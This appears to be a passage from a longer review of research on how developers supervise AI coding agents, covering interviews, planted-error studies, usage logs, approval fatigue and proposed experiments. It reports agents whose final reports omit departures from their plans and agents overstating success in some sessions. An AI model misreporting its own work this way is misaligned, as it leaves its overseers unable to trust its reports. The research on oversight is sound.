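Professional software developers should be better at supervising agents, since they can read the code that the agents write. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly for work, and twelve worked for the same company as the researchers. They rarely watched an agent while it ran. Most of their checking came afterwards, when they used four shortcuts:

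- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary of changes, and expected problems to stand out.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

The researchers see signs of automation bias in the last of these, but lack of knowledge may be enough to explain it. One developer had used an agent to write a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go. Paying closer attention wouldn't help such a developer much. They would need tests or a colleague who knows the language.

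Interviews show what people say they do, which may differ from what they do. One developer said, "I just look at the plan," and added, "That's what everyone does." This describes a habit and a belief about other people, not what the developer was thinking during a particular review. The developer may also try out the finished program but not think to mention it. The researchers, too, were inferring when they concluded that developers assume the agent will follow its plan. Another developer claimed to read and approve every line, which an interview can't confirm.

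Dhanorkar and colleagues chose experienced users in well-funded organisations, and these users' agents mostly worked on small tasks. A quick look may be enough to check a small change, so these developers might review a longer run differently.

### Testing whether people treat a plan as proof

An agent's plan is weak evidence of what it did, and its final report may not show where it departed from the plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' plans, logged actions and final reports across 5,851 sessions in which developers used the agents on their own projects. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. This is not a fault in itself, because a developer doesn't need to hear about every file the agent opened.

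The comparison between plans and reports is more worrying. The researchers sorted actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running code, and measured how far an agent had departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − (longest sequence of steps shared by plan and log, in order) / (number of steps in the plan).

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so the divergence is one third. If the agent still reports all three steps, all of the report matches the plan, but only two thirds matches the log. The researchers subtract the second share from the first and get one third. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

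Reports were not closer to the plan overall, but they got closer to it as agents departed further from their plans. A developer who compares the report with the plan may therefore be reassured by a match even though the agent did something else.

These measures are crude, since changing the wrong file counts the same as changing the right one. The researchers also used a language model to judge whether claims in the reports were true, but its judgements matched hand coding on only 55 of 99 claims, so they drew no conclusions from them. The study shows that reports are incomplete and tend to drift towards the plan, but it doesn't show how often they are false.

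An observed session could test whether developers really treat a plan as proof. Suppose that developers approve an agent's plan to change how an online shop calculates discounts and then run the tests for the website and the phone app. Researchers prepare three saved runs:

1. The agent follows the plan, and the change works.
2. The agent skips the app tests, and the change breaks the app.
3. The agent replaces the planned app tests with better ones, and the change works.

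Each run ends with the message "Discount updated, tests pass." In the second run, the website tests did pass, but the log shows that the agent never tested the app. The third run is included so that developers who object to every departure from the plan aren't mistaken for developers who are good at finding errors.

All the developers would see the plan at the start, but only half could see it while reviewing the result. If developers treat the plan as proof that the work was done, those who can still see it should open the log less often and miss the broken app more often. If they use it as a checklist, those who can see it should catch the problem more often. Thinking aloud would help show how each developer uses the plan. Someone who says "It was going to run both sets, so that's covered" is treating it as proof, while someone who says "I can only see one set of tests" is using it as a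 checklist.

The developers should not know beforehand that the study is about plans, and they should also judge several unrelated runs. A separate group could do the same reviews in silence, to check whether speaking makes people more likely to open the log.

### Developers at work with current agents

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using Claude Code, Codex and other current agents on their own projects. The developers thought aloud for about 40 minutes, with reminders after long silences, and then drew diagrams of how they supervise agents.

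The developers distinguished between monitoring an agent and waiting for it. While waiting, some gave instructions to another agent, and one said they sometimes watched YouTube. Another developer alternated between reading the agent's output and doing something else, and stopped the agent if "something seems really off". The comment about YouTube seems to describe a habit, and people may behave differently when a researcher is watching. But these accounts suggest that many signals appear while nobody is looking at the agent's output. Researchers who study agents should record what else is on the user's screen. Otherwise, they might think someone overlooked a signal when that person was in another window.

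The study did not include planted errors, so it can't show how well the developers reviewed the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did plant errors, but did not ask people to think aloud. The 36 participants were given six short Python tasks and a coding agent that the researchers controlled. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed a required check, which participants knew covered only basic functions.

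In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. A participant could reveal the defect by entering a $20 charge and a $20 refund, which should total zero, but not by testing a cancelled charge.

| What happened to the hidden defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
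| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not this one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Few participants took a shortcut that developers described in interviews, treating a passing check as complete proof. But in 23 cases they added only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work, which may have felt thorough without testing the requirement the agent had missed. Participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix. They fixed 39% of defects overall, but the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to other kinds of code.

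A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. Participants also fixed more defects after they saw their results halfway through (51%, up from 28%). One said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", so some of the improvement may come from suspicion of the study.

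Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing (62% versus 43%). The researchers suggest that participants may have been reading or thinking during these pauses. However, fixing a defect also takes time, and some of the pauses may have been spent waiting for the agent. Thinking aloud could help distinguish these explanations, although people often fall silent when thinking hard.

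Thinking aloud would be most useful for the five cases in which participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. Someone shown a total of $20 instead of zero may not have read the number, may have miscalculated the total themselves, or may have assumed that refunds appeared elsewhere. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded where participants were looking, but gaze data can't distinguish between these explanations. A participant who said "twenty, good" would have read the number and expected the wrong total, so a clearer display would not have helped.

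## What logs record and what speech adds

The think-aloud studies of agents each involved a few dozen people at most, while the companies that make agents have records of far more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. In a later report, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. But these records consist of prompts, clicks, commands and times, so analysts have to infer why users did what they did.

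### From events to inferences

| What the log records | What analysts often infer | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts a suggestion | They think it is right | They want to read it in the editor, or reuse part of it |
| The user approves an action | They have reviewed it and think it is safe | They didn't read it, or they have a backup |
| The user edits the output | They found a fault | They changed their mind about what they wanted |
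| A long time passes before a decision | They were checking carefully | They were reading something else or had left the desk |
| The user opens a source | They checked the answer | They missed the relevant passage |
| The user interrupts the agent | They saw it going wrong | They already had what they needed |

Some of these inferences are built into the data before anyone analyses it. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues, 2025) recorded eight kinds of event while students programmed with Amazon's code generator, such as inserting text, copying it and leaving the editor. The researchers counted leaving the editor and then pasting something as using an outside source. Some students had no recorded events for a task, which may mean that they didn't use the suggestions or that the logging failed.

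One student in that study accepted the suggested comment "Write a program that prints your favorite color", deleted most of it, and used the first few words to begin a different request. Measured by acceptance rate, this would be a success for the tool. Several students also had long gaps between events. The researchers thought these students might have been learning the tool, unsure how to use it, or relying on their own knowledge.

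Interruptions are just as ambiguous. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% each, users had received enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. Counting every interruption as a caught error would greatly overstate how many errors users catch.

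Agreement with a system that is usually right is also weak evidence of automation bias. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an experiment with an automated aid that was right 87% of the time, participants agreed with the aid in 87% of trials. The researchers noted that people could reach this figure by agreeing blindly or by judging well on their own, so they looked only at the trials where the aid was wrong. Participants still agreed with it in 71% of those. Ordinary logs seldom allow this analysis because nobody has established which outputs were wrong.

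### Approval and interruption in coding agents

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, though users can usually turn these requests off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

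Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, so the figures may partly reflect differences between those who quit and those who stayed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would give them more reasons to interrupt.

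Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to log them publicly. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7% by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found the opposite on complex tasks. The two studies covered different users and periods, so neither result describes coding agents in general.

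Pushback is fairly good evidence that a user noticed a problem, although a language model classified it as pushback. A lack of pushback is harder to interpret. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, users kept 65% of what it wrote, compared with 56% when they shared the writing with it. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better output or less scrutiny.

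Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the highest approval rate. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Anthropic suggests that many people approve requests reflexively.

The approval rate alone doesn't establish automation bias. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve the other 99%. Comparing it with the approval rate for plans isn't decisive either, because a plan gives users more to disagree with. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, but there is often little to object to in a command that lists the files in a folder.

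### The argument that approvals cause fatigue

Approval fatigue is the drop in attention people pay to requests after approving many. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it is predictable because users have to judge whether each action is safe while trying to finish their own work. The agent also produces information faster than anyone can review it. When decisions become routine, people tend to switch from deliberate reasoning to quick, habitual responses, and they don't easily switch back when an unusual request appears.

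They also warn that if developers train future models on users' responses, approvals that people gave without paying attention could reinforce behaviour that nobody checked. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes a similar point about software that learns which permissions a user wants, since repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference.

Interviews support part of the argument. One practitioner in that study worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another often approved requests because they were in a rush. In the accompanying survey, 34% said they had become less careful over time. Some people therefore recognise fatigue in themselves, but people are poor judges of their own attention, so the 48% who said they read requests carefully may not all do so.

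A test with a known danger is more informative. Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

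The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but sessions with many requests may also have involved different tasks, or testers who clicked through requests faster from the start. The low overall rate is harder to explain by fatigue, since 17% is already low. The test environment contained nothing of the testers' own, so some may have read the command and not cared what it destroyed. Think-aloud recordings of even 30 testers would have helped to distinguish those who missed the danger from those who noticed it but didn't mind because they were using a test machine.

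Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The article announced that an automated check would replace most permission requests by default, and the check stopped 89% of the same commands.

### What a fast approval can mean

A developer who approves a command half a second after it appears may not have read it. Or they may have seen the agent run the same command safely many times, in which case their trust may be justified. They may also be relying on a safeguard elsewhere. Three practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. About half of the survey respondents checked the result after the agent finished.

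Reading an approval request carefully does not always reveal its risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. It linked 80 of them to automatic approval and 31 to requests that gave users too little information. For instance, the request "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, which the request doesn't show. These reports can't be used to estimate how often approvals go wrong, because people don't report the approvals that cause no trouble.

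A later check can justify a quick approval only if it would reveal the harm in time. Reading the finished code will reveal a badly written function, but it may not reveal that the agent read a password file or deleted customer records while writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how closely they reviewed an agent's code and its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

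Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines that have changed, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. But developers who had heard of security incidents or bad practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who had not (70% against 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long developers had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more incidents and approved more requests.

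These self-reports don't show what anyone did with a particular request, but they give researchers a reason not to measure care by approval time alone. Two developers with identical logs could differ in whether they later inspect the changes, and the logging software may not cover the program they use to inspect them.

### The same log can call for different remedies

In the invented study of claims handlers, a log of scrolling would identify the six wrong answers where the handler never brought the contradictory last line onto the screen. In ten others the line did appear, and the handler missed the contradiction in five and saw but dismissed it in five. Logs would not distinguish these two groups, because all ten cases would show the handler scrolling down, leaving the policy closed and sending £250.

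The insurer would need different remedies for these two groups. If handlers don't notice the conflict, the assistant could show the two figures side by side or display a warning. In the invented study, handlers noticed the conflict in 13 cases and caught the error in 6 of them. If a warning made handlers notice it in the other five cases, and they then caught errors at the same rate, the insurer would catch about two more errors (5 × 6/13 ≈ 2.3).

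A warning would do little for handlers who had already seen the conflict, and they might just click past it. They might check more often if the assistant opened the right page of the policy. If they believed the assistant had a newer version of the policy, it could show the date of the version it used. With only the log, the insurer might add a warning, see a small improvement and conclude that the remaining handlers were careless.

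Time on screen only partly solves the problem. A handler who spends eight seconds on the last line has probably had time to read it, but may have been on the phone instead.

### Programmers who labelled their own recordings

An early attempt to add reasons to logs used the 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as people typed. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers watch recordings of their own sessions. The software split each recording at logged events, such as when a suggestion appeared or the programmer accepted it. The programmers then labelled what they had been doing in each segment, 3,137 in total.

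One of the labels was "Deferring Thought For Later", for accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it but planning to do so later. Some programmers did this because suggestions appeared in a single colour, and they wanted to read the code with the editor's normal highlighting. Others accepted several lines one at a time and then judged them together. In the log, both look like quick, trusting acceptances. When the researchers included the activities that programmers had labelled, their estimate of the time spent dealing with Copilot nearly doubled.

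The labels share the weaknesses of other retrospective reports, and programmers could give each segment only one label. A programmer who glanced at a suggestion, doubted it and then wrote new code would label the whole segment as writing. The method is good for estimating how people spend their time, but it can easily miss a moment of doubt.

### What developers ask, do and understand

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) combined three kinds of evidence in a method they call Say, Do, Understand. "Say" covers what developers write to the agent, "Do" covers their activity on screen, and "Understand" covers what they can explain afterwards. Ten experienced developers spent up to 2.25 hours using Copilot, now a full coding agent, to add features to a golf application they had never seen. The researchers ran 136 automated tests on the resulting code and scored the developers'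 explanations out of 14.

Test results and understanding roughly matched for eight of the ten participants. Four were in the upper half on both measures, and four were in the lower half on both. Of the other two, P06 scored 0 for understanding with code that passed 112 tests, and admitted, "I didn't really look at any files." P08 scored 10 for understanding with code that passed only 31 tests. A manager who looked only at the tests would prefer P06's work, but P06 would have difficulty repairing it.

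The developers who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time running tests themselves. One developer, P06, asked for a check in 29.5% of prompts, and the four developers who scored low on both measures asked for one in 20%. This suggests that some people delegate the checking to the agent along with the work, so a logged request like "please verify this" could be mistaken for diligence.

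The pattern is weaker than it sounds. The published averages imply that the four developers who did well on both measures asked for checks in about 17% of prompts, not far below 20%. The four who scored low on both spent the most time reviewing the agent's changes, so they may have checked differently rather than less.

The developers explained their process and solution in interviews after each task, or when time ran out, rather than thinking aloud as they worked. P06's remark is therefore good evidence about the session as a whole, but it doesn't show whether P06 noticed anything suspicious along the way. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the screen recordings can't show this either, because someone can leave a window open while looking elsewhere.

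### Looking without acting on what is there

Eye tracking can show where people look, and researchers who study how people work with machines have long used it to measure how closely operators monitor automation. They generally interpret more frequent and longer looks at an automated process as a sign of lower trust, according to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. But people can look at something without understanding it or acting on it. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an eye-tracking study of code review in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

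When an AI suggestion about a mammogram is wrong, the radiologist has the contrary evidence in view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

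That experiment did not track eye movements. Some radiologists may have missed the part of the image that contradicted the suggestion, and others may have looked at it and interpreted it to fit the suggestion. An eye tracker could partly distinguish these cases. It could also show whether a claims handler looked at the £500, but not whether the handler connected it with the £250 above or why they sent the lower figure anyway. P9's remark about the unofficial website at least showed that P9 had understood what was on the screen.

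### Reasoning that users type

Chat logs sometimes contain unprompted thinking aloud. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied people who solved a board-game puzzle with a chat assistant and then similar puzzles without it. Participants gave their reasoning in 36% of their messages about Connect Four and 31% of those about Othello. One participant wrote that they would avoid a move because the opponent could then "block my existing diagonal three".

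People who typed more of their reasoning did better after the assistant was removed (ρ = 0.36 in Othello), and people who asked for the solution more often did worse (ρ = –0.22). While the assistant was available, asking for the solution was correlated with better play, and typing reasoning had no clear correlation with it. These results don't establish causation, since people who like to think through a position may both type more reasoning and learn more from the puzzle.

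Such messages give researchers who study reliance direct evidence of what a user had in mind, without a laboratory or a reminder to keep talking. A user who types "that's not what the manual says, but OK" has noticed a conflict with the manual and dismissed it, in text that a program can search for.

But people write these messages for the assistant, so they leave out whatever they think it doesn't need, and a user who silently accepts an answer types nothing. The messages can also change the assistant's reply. In the Othello study, the assistant was less likely to name the best move when a message contained reasoning, and more likely to reply with a question or a hint. Thinking aloud to a researcher doesn't change the assistant's answer in this way.

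Li and colleagues also gave their assistant the best move in advance, so users had few errors to notice. They chose only people who had done well on a prompt-writing test, and these people may explain themselves more than most.

### What logs do better

Logs are much better than think-aloud studies at finding rare events. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents overstated their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A researcher who watched 20 sessions would have about a 70% chance of seeing none (0.982²⁰ ≈ 0.70), while logs of 18,000 sessions would contain more than 300 cases.

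Logs also show changes over months. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A laboratory session would miss a user writing such a rule, and once the rule is in place, the log contains fewer decisions to study.

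Trends in logs can mislead when the set of users changes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an earlier release of SWE-chat, with 6,000 sessions, in which 44% of the agents' code survived into the final version. In the current release, 59% survived. Agents may have improved, but different developers have also joined the dataset.

Logs of people working silently also provide timings that are unaffected by thinking aloud. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) reports a study in which developers thought aloud while using an agent. The researchers chose not to analyse how long each activity took because speaking could have affected it.

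Most importantly, logs record ordinary work without a researcher in the room. People may check the AI's output more when a researcher is present. SWE-chat is a partial exception because the developers whose sessions it contains had chosen to make them public and may have worked with an audience in mind.

### Combining logs, interviews and an experiment

Researchers can use logs and think-aloud protocols for what each does best. For example, a software company might want to know why its developers approve deletion commands within two seconds.

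The researchers would first select fast approvals of deletion commands from the logs, along with slow approvals, refusals and fast approvals of harmless commands for comparison. Within each group, they should choose episodes at random, regardless of how they ended. Developers would have to agree to this in advance and let the company record their screens. Their managers should not see individual results, or few developers would admit to approving a command without reading it.

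Later the same day, a researcher would replay each episode and ask, "What were you thinking when this request came up?" One developer might say the folder held only temporary files. Another might say they had stopped reading the requests an hour earlier. A third might not remember, and the researcher should record that answer instead of pressing for a reason.

The researchers deliberately chose many risky episodes, so they must weight the answers before estimating how common each reason is. For example, a log might contain 9,500 approvals of harmless commands and 500 approvals of deletions, with 40 interviews about each kind. If developers had approved 10% of the harmless commands and 40% of the deletions without reading them, the simple average would be 25%. Weighting by the number of approvals of each kind would give (950 + 200) / 10,000, or 11.5%.

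If many developers mention fatigue, researchers can test whether it is the cause by randomly assigning developers to one of three versions of the agent. The first asks about every action, the second asks only about risky ones, and the third asks about every action but marks the risky ones in red. Each developer would also receive one planted request to delete something important, which the software would never carry out. Developers who receive fewer requests may pay attention because each one looks more important, so the third version is needed to separate that effect from fatigue.

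If the second version helps developers catch the planted command and the third doesn't, fatigue is the more likely explanation. If both help equally, developers may mainly have needed to know which requests mattered. The researchers would also count refusals of harmless requests. If developers normally catch 13.6% of such commands, as Anthropic's testers did, each group would need about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%.

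Most developers should work silently, so that talking doesn't affect the result. A few extra developers in each group could think aloud, and the researchers would analyse their results separately. If neither new version improved the catch rate, the fatigue explanation would lose much of its support, no matter how many developers had given it in the interviews.
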